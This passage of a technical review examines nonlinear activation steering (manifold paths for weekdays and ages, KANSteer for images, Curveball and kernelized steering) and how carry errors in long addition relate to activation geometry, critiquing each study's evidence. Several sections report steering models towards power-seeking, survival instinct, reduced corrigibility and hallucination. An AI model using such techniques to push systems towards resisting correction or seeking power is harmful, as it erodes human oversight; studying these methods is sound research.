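The high correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order themselves. Suppose the average activations for the letters had no order and were all equally far apart, and the same was true of the outputs. A curve drawn through either set in alphabetical order would still have steps of about equal length. Distances along both curves would then grow with the number of letters in between, so they would correlate almost perfectly. The results for weekdays and months are better evidence of a real order, because there they took the order from the activations.

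The steering results don't depend on these correlations, but the two paths differ in more than their shape. The curved path changes only the 64 chosen components and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight path replaces the whole activation with a mixture of two averages and so loses the prompt's other information. This could explain some of the roughly threefold difference in naturalness. A fairer baseline would be a straight path that changes only the same 64 components.

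In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and could change only 32 components. The paths it found bent towards the activation curve. As Venkatesh and Kurapath pointed out, quite different activations can give the same output, so the search could have succeeded without coming near the curve. An R² of 1 would mean that a path lay exactly on the curve. The R² for ages was 0.47, much lower than for the others but still well above that of the straight line.

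The method also worked in two dimensions. When the prompt was a long random walk over words assigned to a 5 × 5 grid, the activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one axis of the sheet changed only the predicted column, and steering along the other changed only the row.

#### A simulated car

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the test on a small video model that predicts the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. They steered the car's position from near the bottom of the valley to near the top of the hill. On the straight path, the frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. On the curved path, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

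The distance correlations were 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines. But the "output" here was a set of position probabilities that Wurgaft and colleagues calculated from the activation's distance to the average for each position. The two curves therefore match partly because of how the output was calculated, and the frames are better evidence.

### Why a straight path skips days

The simple circle is enough to produce these jumps. Monday and Thursday are 154.3° apart, so the midpoint of the line between them is cos(77.1°) = 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is so close to the centre that each scores only 0.20 with the probes from above, while Monday and Thursday each score 0.05. At every point on the circle, at least one day scores 0.90 or more.

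Now suppose that an unrelated word always scores 0.35. Along the straight line, Monday's score falls below 0.35 about a third of the way across, before Tuesday overtakes it, and by then Tuesday's score is also below 0.35. The unrelated word leads until Thursday's score passes 0.35 about two thirds of the way across, so neither Tuesday nor Wednesday ever leads. Wurgaft and colleagues saw something like this in Llama, where unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer near the middle of a straight path.

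The straight and curved paths hardly differ between neighbouring days. The midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, close to the circle. For any pair of days, both paths start and end at the same points on the circle, so the curve helps only when steering stops partway.

### Whether there is anything between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the circle represents time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

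They first moved the activation around the circle at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, the change was smoother, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' study. Few layers remain after layer 28, so the output follows the activation fairly directly. A smooth change in the output there is weak evidence that the points between days represent anything in the model.

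Next, Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was weakest around the seven days, and these regions of weak effect extended inwards and outwards from the circle, like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier research had found that natural activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect, which would make the days natural states and the arcs between them unnatural. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know how reliably this test identifies natural activations. Part of the pattern came from the output scores for the weekday words, though a weaker version remained without them.

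The arcs didn't encode the time of day in any way the model used. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

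Activations from sentences that left the day uncertain didn't fill the arcs either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's spoke but moved inwards. When the two days were equally likely, the activation was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. Natural activations can therefore lie inside the circle, and being near the centre may partly represent doubt.

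Gupta and colleagues also examined nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. The words before the weekday mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together, without rotating the circle they form. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters with few points between them.

Weekdays may be unusually discrete, since text rarely refers to anything between Monday and Tuesday. Two other studies looked at quantities with meaningful intermediate values.

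### Steering a model's estimate of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. Linear probes also worked on this curve, telling nine different means apart with 87% accuracy at the earliest layer and 99% at the last.

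Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the model's estimate from 300 to 500 at the last layer. They added half the difference between the mean activations for 700 and 300. The output's mean reached 500, but its spread became much too large. When they moved the activation along a fitted curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

Averaging the probabilities of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100 gives a wider distribution, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Steering at the last layer instead averages the model's output scores, apart from a rescaling, and these are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant. Averaging the logarithms of two normal distributions with the same spread gives a normal distribution halfway between them, also with that spread. If the model's outputs had been exactly normal,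 the straight path would not have widened them. The distortion probably comes from departures from normality, such as tails that fall off too slowly. A straight path through a curved set of activations therefore doesn't have to distort the output, because the effect also depends on how the remaining computation turns activations into probabilities.

The model's own activations also leave the curve when its estimate changes. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through the prompt, the output's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A wide distribution is sensible when the evidence has just changed. The curved path is better for producing a confident estimate of 500, but the model doesn't naturally move between estimates that way.

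### Learning a path for images

Intermediate values are clearer in images, because a researcher can ask for them directly. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) studied the image generator FLUX.1 with ordered lists of five descriptions, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated all five images from the same initial noise so that little else would differ. The activations for the three middle descriptions lay well off the straight line between those for the first and last.

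Their method, KANSteer, learns two functions. An encoder e turns an activation x into a single number, its position along the concept, and a decoder γ turns a position into a point in activation space. Steering by an amount α gives

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If the learned path is straight, γ(z) = c + zw for some vectors c and w, and the last two terms reduce to αw, which is fixed additive steering. If the path bends, the same α shifts the activation in different directions depending on where it starts. This method changes the existing activation instead of replacing it with an average, as manifold steering does, so the rest of the image can stay much the same.

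Butt and colleagues compared KANSteer with the best straight line fitted to the same descriptions. In the fastest version of FLUX.1, straight steering tended to keep the original hair and then jump to the final style, while KANSteer passed through wavy hair on the way. By a standard measure, the distance between the steered images and images generated directly from the descriptions was 28.6 for KANSteer and 47.9 for straight steering. When they fitted both methods to only the first three descriptions and steered towards all five, KANSteer still had the lower distance (61.7 against 89.1).

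The learned path only partly described how the activations changed, leaving 47% of the variation between descriptions unexplained, compared with 62% for the straight line. The curve's advantage varied between concepts. For human age, whose path is closer to a straight line, both methods reached the final age and differed mainly in how gradually they did so.

### Activations that no prompt can produce

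Wurgaft and colleagues argue that straight paths work badly because they leave the region of natural activations. This problem seems to be universal, because *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, adding a steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could have produced.

The proof uses the fact that there are only countably many prompts, since each is a finite sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each prompt gives a single activation at a given layer and position. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other is a function of the model's parameters. In transformers with suitably smooth components, this function equals its Taylor series near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters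 with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues showed that it isn't zero everywhere, so the two activations match exactly with probability zero. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any such match exists is also zero. The result covers steering vectors computed as a difference of means, which depend on the same parameters.

Requiring an exact match is a very strict standard, though. Suppose the only reachable numbers between 0 and 1 are the multiples of 0.001. If we add a random amount to one of them, the result will almost surely not be another multiple, but if it is still between 0 and 1, it will be within 0.0005 of one. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones.

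The theorem therefore can't explain why curved paths do better than straight ones. The same reasoning suggests that nearly every point on a fitted curve is also unreachable, including the averages it passes through, since no prompt generally produces the average of several activations. The model's behaviour depends on how later layers respond to an activation. In the earlier example of the unused copy, no input produces (1, 5), yet it gives the same output as (1, 1). A reachable activation can still be harmful, as the natural activation for "Tuesday" is when the right answer is Wednesday.

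The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them. With coarse enough rounding, a steered activation could match a natural one. The result's more important implication is that if steering makes a model do something, we can't conclude that some prompt would make it do the same in ordinary use.

### From smoother transitions to corrections

None of these studies counted how many errors steering corrected or introduced. The weekday task would allow such a count, since Llama 3 8B got 20 of the 49 questions wrong in Engels and colleagues' test. But moving the activation along the curve to the right answer requires knowing that answer, and anyone who knows it can substitute that day's activation directly.

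Steering along a curve could help when a model's answers are always shifted by the same amount. If a model always answered one day too late, moving its activation back one step around the circle would correct every answer without anyone needing to know the right day. But on a perfect circle, a fixed rotation does the same thing, so the correction could still be linear.

Fitting the curve also requires labelled examples, and usually a known order. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order, and Butt and colleagues chose five ordered descriptions for each concept. In the language tasks, the answers were the values along the curve, and the model gave each one in a single output step. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours such as refusal or flattery, which unfold over many tokens, might not have such a simple geometry. The options in a medical exam question usually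 have no order, so there may be no meaningful curve from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, and a point halfway between them would not be a useful answer.

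## Behavioural traits: nonlinear steering with kernels

Weekdays and ages have a natural order, so researchers can fit a curve and steer along it. For traits such as rudeness or power-seeking, they usually have only two sets of examples, one with the trait and one without. Two methods from 2026 use *kernels* to learn a nonlinear shift from such sets.

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two vectors and equals the dot product of some list of features of x with the same features of y. For two-dimensional vectors, (x·y)² is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y), where

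φ(x) = (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²).

For activations with 4,096 coordinates, φ(x) has about 8.4 million, but computing the kernel still takes only one dot product and one squaring. A method that needs only dot products can therefore work in the larger feature space without computing φ(x).

This helps with the earlier example of two classes with the same mean. Both A points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the features (1, √2, 1), and both B points have (1, −√2, 1). The difference of means was zero in the original space, but in feature space it is (0, −2√2, 0).

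Mapping from feature space back to the original space is harder. Halfway from A to B, the features are (1, 0, 1). No point has these features, because x₁x₂ can't be 0 when x₁² and x₂² are both 1. At the end of the shift, two points fit equally well, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their average, (0, 0), belongs to neither class. Curveball steering uses an approximate inverse, while kernelized activation steering needs no inverse because it follows the slope of a score in the original space. With the linear kernel x·y, the features are the vector itself, and both methods reduce to adding a fixed vector.

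### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, use kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation in feature space. Their kernel is (x·y + γ)^p, usually with p equal to 2 or 3, and they keep 20 directions. This gives every activation h a code e(h) of 20 numbers. They take the difference between the two classes' average codes, scale it to length 1 to get u, and add αu to the code. An approximate inverse g then turns codes back into activations:

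h′ = h + g(e(h) + αu) − g(e(h)).

The part of h that g can't reconstruct, h − g(e(h)), is the *residual*. The method adds it back after the shift, so α = 0 leaves the activation unchanged, however poor the inverse is. KANSteer's update for images had the same form. If the kernel is linear and g is the usual linear reconstruction, the last two terms add up to α times a fixed vector.

#### Steering on a sphere

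Raval and colleagues tested whether curvature matters by placing two classes on separate patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ and mapping the sphere into 512 dimensions with a random matrix. They varied the curvature κ from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength α from 0 to 20. Below κ = 2, Curveball and linear steering with the difference of means performed similarly. Above about κ = 8, linear steering pushed points far from the data, and at the highest curvatures Curveball's deviation was about a third as large. Curveball also ended at least as close to the centre of the target class as linear steering in 72.9% of the combinations of κ and α.

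This design favours Curveball in two ways. First, a sphere with higher curvature is smaller. At κ = 20 it is only 1 unit across before the random mapping, so unless that mapping stretches distances a great deal, many of the linear pushes were much longer than the gap between the classes and would have overshot on a flat surface too. At the right strength, adding the difference of means moves the centre of one class exactly to the centre of the other, whatever the curvature.

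Second, the inverse in this experiment was a weighted average of training points. An average can't leave the region those points span, so large values of α could do little harm. Running the same inverse with a linear kernel would show whether the polynomial kernel contributed anything.

#### Results on eight traits

Raval and colleagues then steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, using thousands of generated examples per trait. For four traits, they used two-choice questions and measured how much steering raised the probability of the option that matched the trait. For the other four, a judge model scored written answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the increases, in points.

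| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

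Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight two-choice comparisons, which covered traits such as corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown by people). On written answers it did better in three comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four, scoring almost 60 points lower for rudeness on Llama. The abstract's statement that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering therefore fits only the two-choice questions.

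The two-choice figures are the largest increases at any strength tried. Raval and colleagues don't report how these shifts affected the models' other abilities, so Curveball may have gained more partly by disturbing the models more. The linear results on Phi are also odd, because the same kind of vector raised trait scores by 61 to 90 points in written answers but barely affected the two-choice questions. A range of strengths that was too small for those questions could explain this as well as curvature could.

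Raval and colleagues attribute Curveball's success to its ability to shift different activations differently. When they grouped the activations without corrigibility into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each, the vectors differed considerably from the overall one. Like Braun's results, this shows that a single vector is a compromise. But a matrix can also shift each cluster differently, and the comparison didn't include one.

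Raval and colleagues also suggest predicting when Curveball will help by checking whether it makes larger shifts where the paired examples are further apart. On Llama, the rank correlation between shift size and distance was 0.38 to 0.54 for the three two-choice traits on which Curveball did better, and −0.42 for corrigibility, on which it did worse. It was close to zero for most of the written traits, where results were mixed. The pattern is promising, but they found it in the same results it is meant to predict. They also measured it only on Llama, while Curveball's largest gain was for corrigibility on Phi.

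### Measuring curvature with a ratio of distances

The paper's main evidence that activation space is curved comes from variational autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short code and rebuild it with a decoder. These codes are separate from the kernel PCA codes used for steering. The decoder maps any path between two codes to a path in activation space, and the *geodesic distance* is the length of the shortest path produced this way. Raval and colleagues divided this by the straight-line distance between the codes and averaged the ratio over 500 pairs for each of four traits. They took ratios well above 1 as evidence against a linear geometry.

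The size of the ratio doesn't show curvature, because the numerator is a length in activation space and the denominator is a length in code space, whose scale is arbitrary. For example, the decoder x = 2z is flat, but it doubles the length of every path, so the ratio is 2 for every pair of codes. A spread of ratios doesn't show curvature either, because the decoder x = (2z₁, z₂) is also flat, yet its ratio varies from 1 to 2 depending on the direction between the codes. The appendix gives the same formula and doesn't normalise for scale.

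Training also pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, however spread out the activations are. The ratio therefore depends heavily on this spread, which could also explain why the ratio differed between traits.

The test builds on literature that describes this problem. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, note that a code space generally has no physical units. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, proved that, under mild conditions, geodesic distances are the same for all decoders that describe the data equally well. Straight-line distances between codes don't have this property unless the decoder is restricted to flat surfaces. When they retrained image models 30 times, the geodesic distances between the same pairs of images varied much less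 than the straight-line ones. The test therefore divides a meaningful quantity, the geodesic distance, by the straight-line distance, which can change each time someone trains the autoencoder.

Using several autoencoders adds another problem. Raval and colleagues describe complete autoencoders trained independently, and they average the decoders' local measures of length at the same code. If each autoencoder has its own encoder, that code can stand for unrelated activations in each. The 2024 method avoids this by sharing one encoder among many decoders, so a given code refers to the same activation for all of them.

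A simple fix would be to divide the geodesic distance by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations, ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖. The ratio would then be 1 for any flat decoder and π/2 (about 1.57) for opposite points on a circle. The activations for these traits may well be curved, but the published ratios aren't evidence of it, so they can't explain why Curveball sometimes did better.

### Kernelized activation steering

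Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, avoid both the reduced space and the inverse. Their method, KAS, keeps a set of source activations aᵢ, which lack the desired behaviour, and a set of target activations bⱼ, which have it. It gives any activation x the score

Π(x) = average of k(x, bⱼ) − average of k(x, aᵢ),

which is high when x resembles the targets more than the sources. KAS then moves x in the direction in which the score rises fastest, usually in a single step. With the linear kernel, Π(x) is x·v, where v is the difference of means. Its slope is v everywhere, so KAS becomes fixed additive steering.

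The default is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), whose width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The gradient of the score is then

∇Π(x) = (1/σ²) [average of k(x, bⱼ)(bⱼ − x) − average of k(x, aᵢ)(aᵢ − x)].

Each target pulls x towards itself, each source pushes it away, and nearby examples usually count for more.

#### One source between two targets

Suppose there is one source at 0 and two targets at −1 and 1. The difference of means is zero, so additive steering has no direction to use. Let σ be 0.5 and start at x = 0.2. The similarities are 0.278 to the target at 1, 0.056 to the target at −1 and 0.923 to the source. The gradient is

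4 × [½(0.278 × 0.8 − 0.056 × 1.2) + 0.923 × 0.2] ≈ 1.05.

At x = −0.2 it is −1.05, so each point moves towards its nearer target. About 70% of the push comes from the source and 30% from the targets. A point at 0 doesn't move, because the forces cancel.

The width matters even here. With σ = 0.5, the score peaks at about 1.16, slightly past the target. With σ = 1, it peaks at about 1.88, so following the slope to the top would move the point almost twice as far as the target.

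In practice, KAS uses only the gradient's direction and sets the step length separately. In their main trait comparison, Abdullaev and colleagues set the step length to α‖v‖, so that KAS and additive steering moved activations equally far at the same layer and strength. This makes the comparison fairer, but this version would not move activations in the example, where v is zero. Real class means are never exactly equal, and tuning α can make up for a small v.

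#### The link to a statistical test

The score also appears in a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Maximum mean discrepancy* is the largest difference between a function's average values under two distributions, over all functions of limited size in the kernel's feature space. The function that achieves this difference, the *witness function*, is high where points from the target distribution are more common and low where points from the source distribution are. Abdullaev and colleagues show that Π estimates this function, up to a constant factor.

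A linear kernel gives zero discrepancy whenever the means of the distributions match, whereas a Gaussian kernel does so only if the distributions are identical. With a Gaussian kernel, KAS can therefore in principle use any difference between the distributions, including differences the model doesn't use, as with the unused copy.

### KAS on traits and image styles

Abdullaev and colleagues tested six behaviours on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using two-choice questions and a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour. They chose the layer, strength and kernel settings on 50 questions per behaviour and tested on another 50. The table shows the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour, and the average score on short versions of five general benchmarks at the same settings. CHaRS is a transport method that divides activations into clusters.

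| Method | Gemma, behaviour | Gemma, benchmarks | Mistral, behaviour | Mistral, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 21.8% | 71.7% | 31.7% | 69.7% |
| Difference of means | 80.5% | 59.0% | 66.3% | 58.8% |
| CHaRS | 84.4% | 59.7% | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| KAS, Gaussian kernel | 82.5% | 58.7% | 70.5% | 62.6% |
| KAS, best kernel in validation | 83.9% | 56.5% | 81.3% | 62.3% |

On Gemma, KAS gained 3.4 points over the difference of means but lost 2.5 on the benchmarks, so it offers no clear advantage. On Mistral, it was better on both. Nearly half of its 15-point gain there came from one behaviour, preferring immediate rewards. KAS raised the probability of that behaviour to 84%, compared with 44% for the difference of means. The kernel chosen for it depends only on the angle between activations, not their lengths.

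Choosing the right layer mattered more than choosing a kernel. In a separate test on Gemma that considered only two layers, additive steering averaged 44% and KAS with a Gaussian kernel averaged 49%. Searching all layers raised additive steering to 80.5%. Prompting alone was sometimes enough. When the system prompt encouraged Gemma to prefer immediate rewards, it chose the matching answer with 99.99% probability, although similar prompts had little effect on some other behaviours.

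The image test used FLUX.1, the generator that Butt and colleagues steered between hairstyles. Abdullaev and colleagues took 512 captions as sources and the same captions with added style words as targets, then steered images for 60 new captions towards a cyberpunk style. They compared KAS with Mean-AcT, which adds differences of means, at strengths from 0.2 to 1. An image classifier gave the KAS images higher style scores at most strengths. Near full strength, the KAS images still matched the original captions well. The results cover one measured style, and the paper presents them as curves without exact scores.

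### Stored examples, kernel width and overfitting

Both kernel methods have to keep their training examples, whereas a fixed vector can be used without the examples it was computed from. Curveball was fitted to 1,500 to 2,000 activations and compares every new activation with all of them. Activations in Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048 coordinates, so with 2,000 of them stored, projecting once and inverting twice takes about 12 million multiplications per token. That is thousands of times more than adding a vector, but only about 1% of the model's own computation. Abdullaev and colleagues found that 50 questions took 11.61 seconds with KAS, 11.48 with additive steering and 11.44 with no steering.

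KAS can also approximate its kernel with fewer stored activations. With 64, the probability of the matching answer fell by about 3 points for immediate rewards but rose by 8 for corrigibility. The approximation worked much worse on another task in the paper, so it isn't a general substitute.

The kernel's width is harder to choose. A common default is the *median heuristic*, which sets σ to the median distance between the stored examples. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, describe it as a safe choice in many circumstances, but with little theory behind it. For activations with thousands of coordinates, the heuristic may also remove much of the reason for using a Gaussian kernel, because distances between high-dimensional points tend to be similar. Most stored examples would then be about σ away and have a similarity of about e^(−1/2),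 or 0.61. If all the similarities were equal, the gradient would point exactly along the difference of means.

A narrower kernel would adapt more to the input but rely on fewer examples. In high-dimensional tests for a difference in means, *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) reports that narrower kernels typically detect the difference less well. Abdullaev and colleagues used the median heuristic in the two-layer test and tuned the kernel settings in the main comparison.

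More settings also mean more ways to overfit. Statisticians who use maximum mean discrepancy typically choose the kernel on one set of data and run the test on another, as Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*. Abdullaev and colleagues did the same, so the choice of kernel did not inflate their test scores, but the 50 questions they used to choose among so many settings are few. For survival instinct on Gemma, they selected the kernel that scored worst of the five on the test questions, at 75.5%, while the other four scored about 82%.

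### Traits are not errors

Neither study measures how many factual or reasoning errors steering corrects. KAS's "hallucination" test steers towards the hallucinated answer. On Gemma, KAS raised the probability of that answer from 24% to 97%, which shows that steering can cause this error. Reversing the sources and targets would test whether it can also prevent it. The trait tests used TruthfulQA only to check for side effects. With the chosen kernels, Gemma's score fell from 54.8% to 44.3% and Mistral's from 60.5% to 52.9%.

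Curveball's self-awareness questions come closest to a factual test. One asks what the model had for breakfast, and the matching answer is that an AI doesn't eat. Raising the probability of such answers makes the model more accurate, but steering it generally towards "I am an AI" would work for many of these questions. Medical or mathematical questions have no such shared answer.

A researcher could use either method on Liu's medical questions by taking activations from wrong answers as sources and activations from right answers as targets. Liu's learned nonlinear adapter moved every activation towards one average over right answers. KAS with a narrow kernel would instead move each activation towards the most similar activations from right answers. That could help if similar activations need similar corrections, but two patients with nearly the same symptoms can need different diagnoses.

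## Arithmetic and reasoning mistakes: explaining errors by position and movement

Most of the studies so far compared right and wrong answers in general. Researchers can explain errors in long addition more specifically, because they know every correct column sum and carry and can check which ones a model got wrong. Another approach tracks how activations change from layer to layer instead of reading them at one layer. Both approaches can predict errors, but there is much less evidence about what causes them.

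### Carry errors in long addition

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. The model writes one digit per token from left to right, so it has to estimate the carry from columns it hasn't reached yet. They stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so none of the errors they studied resulted from an earlier one. They recorded the last-layer activation just before the model wrote each digit, and mainly analysed the activations before the fifth digit.

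The model's output matrix has a vector for each digit from 0 to 9. The activations form ten regions around these vectors, according to the digit the model is about to write. This is expected at the last layer, because the model writes 8 only if the activation scores higher with the vector for 8 than with the others. Each region also contains three clusters, one for each possible carry (0, 1 or 2), so a 4 from a column sum of 4 is in a different cluster from a 4 that comes from 3 plus a carry of 1.

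Clusters with the same column sum form a *trajectory* through neighbouring regions. If the column sum ends in 3, the trajectory runs from 3 through 4 to 5 as the carry rises from 0 to 2. Right answers mostly lie near the cluster centres, and errors lie in the gaps between clusters.

Wen and colleagues call this structure nonlinear, partly because it isn't visible in the two directions with the most variation. But those directions account for only 18% of the variation, so two dimensions may just be too few to show it. Linear probes can read the structure well, as they can with the weekday circles.

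#### From 8 to 9

In one example, with slightly longer numbers, the problem was

651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 = 1,315,288,899,060.

The model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. Its first six digits are correct, but the seventh is 9 instead of 8. The digits in that column are 7, 9 and 2, which add up to 18. The numbers formed by the digits to their right add up to 899,060, which is less than a million, so nothing carries and the correct digit is 8.

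According to Wen and colleagues, the activation should have been in the region for 8, in the cluster for no carry. The trajectory for column sums ending in 8 leads from there into the region for 9, which would be correct if the carry were 1. The activation drifted across the boundary, and the model wrote 9 followed by zeros, as if it had rounded 8.899 million up to 9 million.

The *carry potential*, Φ, measures how close a column is to such an error. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the sums of the columns to the right, then

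Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

and the true carry is Φ rounded down. Here Φ is 0.899. Wen and colleagues assume that the model estimates Φ with normally distributed noise and then rounds down. The chance of an error is then

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.05, the value that fits the ten-digit problems best, the chance is about 2% at Φ = 0.899, 42% at 0.99 and practically zero at 0.5.

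The measured error rates follow this pattern fairly closely (R² = 0.80), with peaks near whole numbers. Wen and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The fitted σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

Φ depends only on the numbers in the problem, so the formula predicts which digits the model is likely to get wrong without using activations. The fit doesn't prove that the model computes Φ, because a model that added up only the next column or two would also err mostly near whole numbers. That can't explain the example, though, where the next column adds up to 7 and at most 2 can carry into it, so that column alone rules out a carry. "Noise" is also imprecise, because the model always chose its most likely token and so should make the same mistake each time.

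### Why the probe scores differ

Wen and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations for the fifth digit:

| What the probe predicts | Possible values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0 to 9 | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 0 to 9 | 98.60% |
| Carry | 0 to 2 | 96.84% |
| True answer | 0 to 9 | 94.85% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 0 to 2 | 92.08% |
| Whether the output is correct | Yes or no | 82.41% |

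The model's output is the easiest target for a probe because the model itself computes the digit by applying a linear map to this activation, and a probe can approximate that map. The true answer is the same digit when the model is right, but when the model is wrong, a probe for the true answer has to label, for example, an activation in the region for 9 as an 8.

Correctness is harder for a linear probe to detect because right and wrong answers alternate along each trajectory, with errors in every gap between clusters, so no single threshold separates them. The score of 82.41% is also less impressive than it looks beside the others, since guessing would give 50%. Because errors are common when Φ is near a whole number, the probe may partly be detecting hard columns rather than errors themselves. Comparing its accuracy with that of a prediction from Φ alone would test this.

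The carry potential scores lower than the carry partly because of how it is scored. The probe estimates Φ as a number, which Wen and colleagues then round down. If the true value is 0.99 and the estimate is 1.01, the estimate is almost perfect but counts as wrong because it rounds down to 1 instead of 0.

#### Accuracy on the errors alone

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 digits right. A probe that only reads the model's output will also be 90% accurate, but it will be wrong on all ten of the model's errors. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that the right answer can be decoded when the model makes a mistake.

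In a correction test, Wen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the true digit at every position, then replaced the model's digits with the network's predictions. Per-digit accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.1%, but the replacement fixed only 31.7% of the wrong digits.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) gives stronger evidence that the right answer can be present in a model's activations when it makes an error. The study used probes to predict the first digit of three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B, on a dataset in which half the model's answers were wrong. The best probes found the true digit with over 90% accuracy, so they must have been right on more than 80% of the errors. The probes don't seem to have done the addition themselves, because at layer 5 probes could recover the digits of the two numbers but not the sum. A probe could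 still be refining a partial result, however. In a different task with about 50 possible answers, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports 73.9% accuracy for a probe on error trials alone.

The same distinction matters for Wen and colleagues' claim that the model usually adds the column correctly and gets only the carry wrong. In one test they combined the column-sum probe's prediction with the true carry, so the result was right only when the probe was. This fixed 69.3% of the errors and preserved 99.0% of the right digits, so the probe was much less accurate on errors than elsewhere. Combining the carry probe with the true column sum instead fixed 65.4% of the errors. A separate probe for the exact column sum scored 89.35% on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which implies at least 79% on the errors. Most errors may well be carry errors, but the evidence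 that the model gets the column sum right seems weaker than the 98.60% figure implies.

### Pushing an activation across the boundary

Wen and colleagues tested whether position on a trajectory controls the digit by steering four examples whose column sums ended in 3. The steering vector pointed from the average activation for a carry of 1 (digit 4) to the average for a carry of 2 (digit 5). They added it at the last layer with varying strength.

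| Φ | True digit | Model's digit | Strength needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | 0.5, to 5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1, to 4 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.3, to 5 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5, to 4 |

The two errors needed smaller pushes than the two right answers, which fits the idea that errors lie near a boundary. But almost no computation remains after the last layer, so adding a vector from activations for 4 to activations for 5 should raise the score of 5 relative to 4 whatever else the vector represents. Close decisions should then need the smallest pushes to flip. The test shows that the activation's final position determines the digit, but not that a faulty carry estimate put it there.

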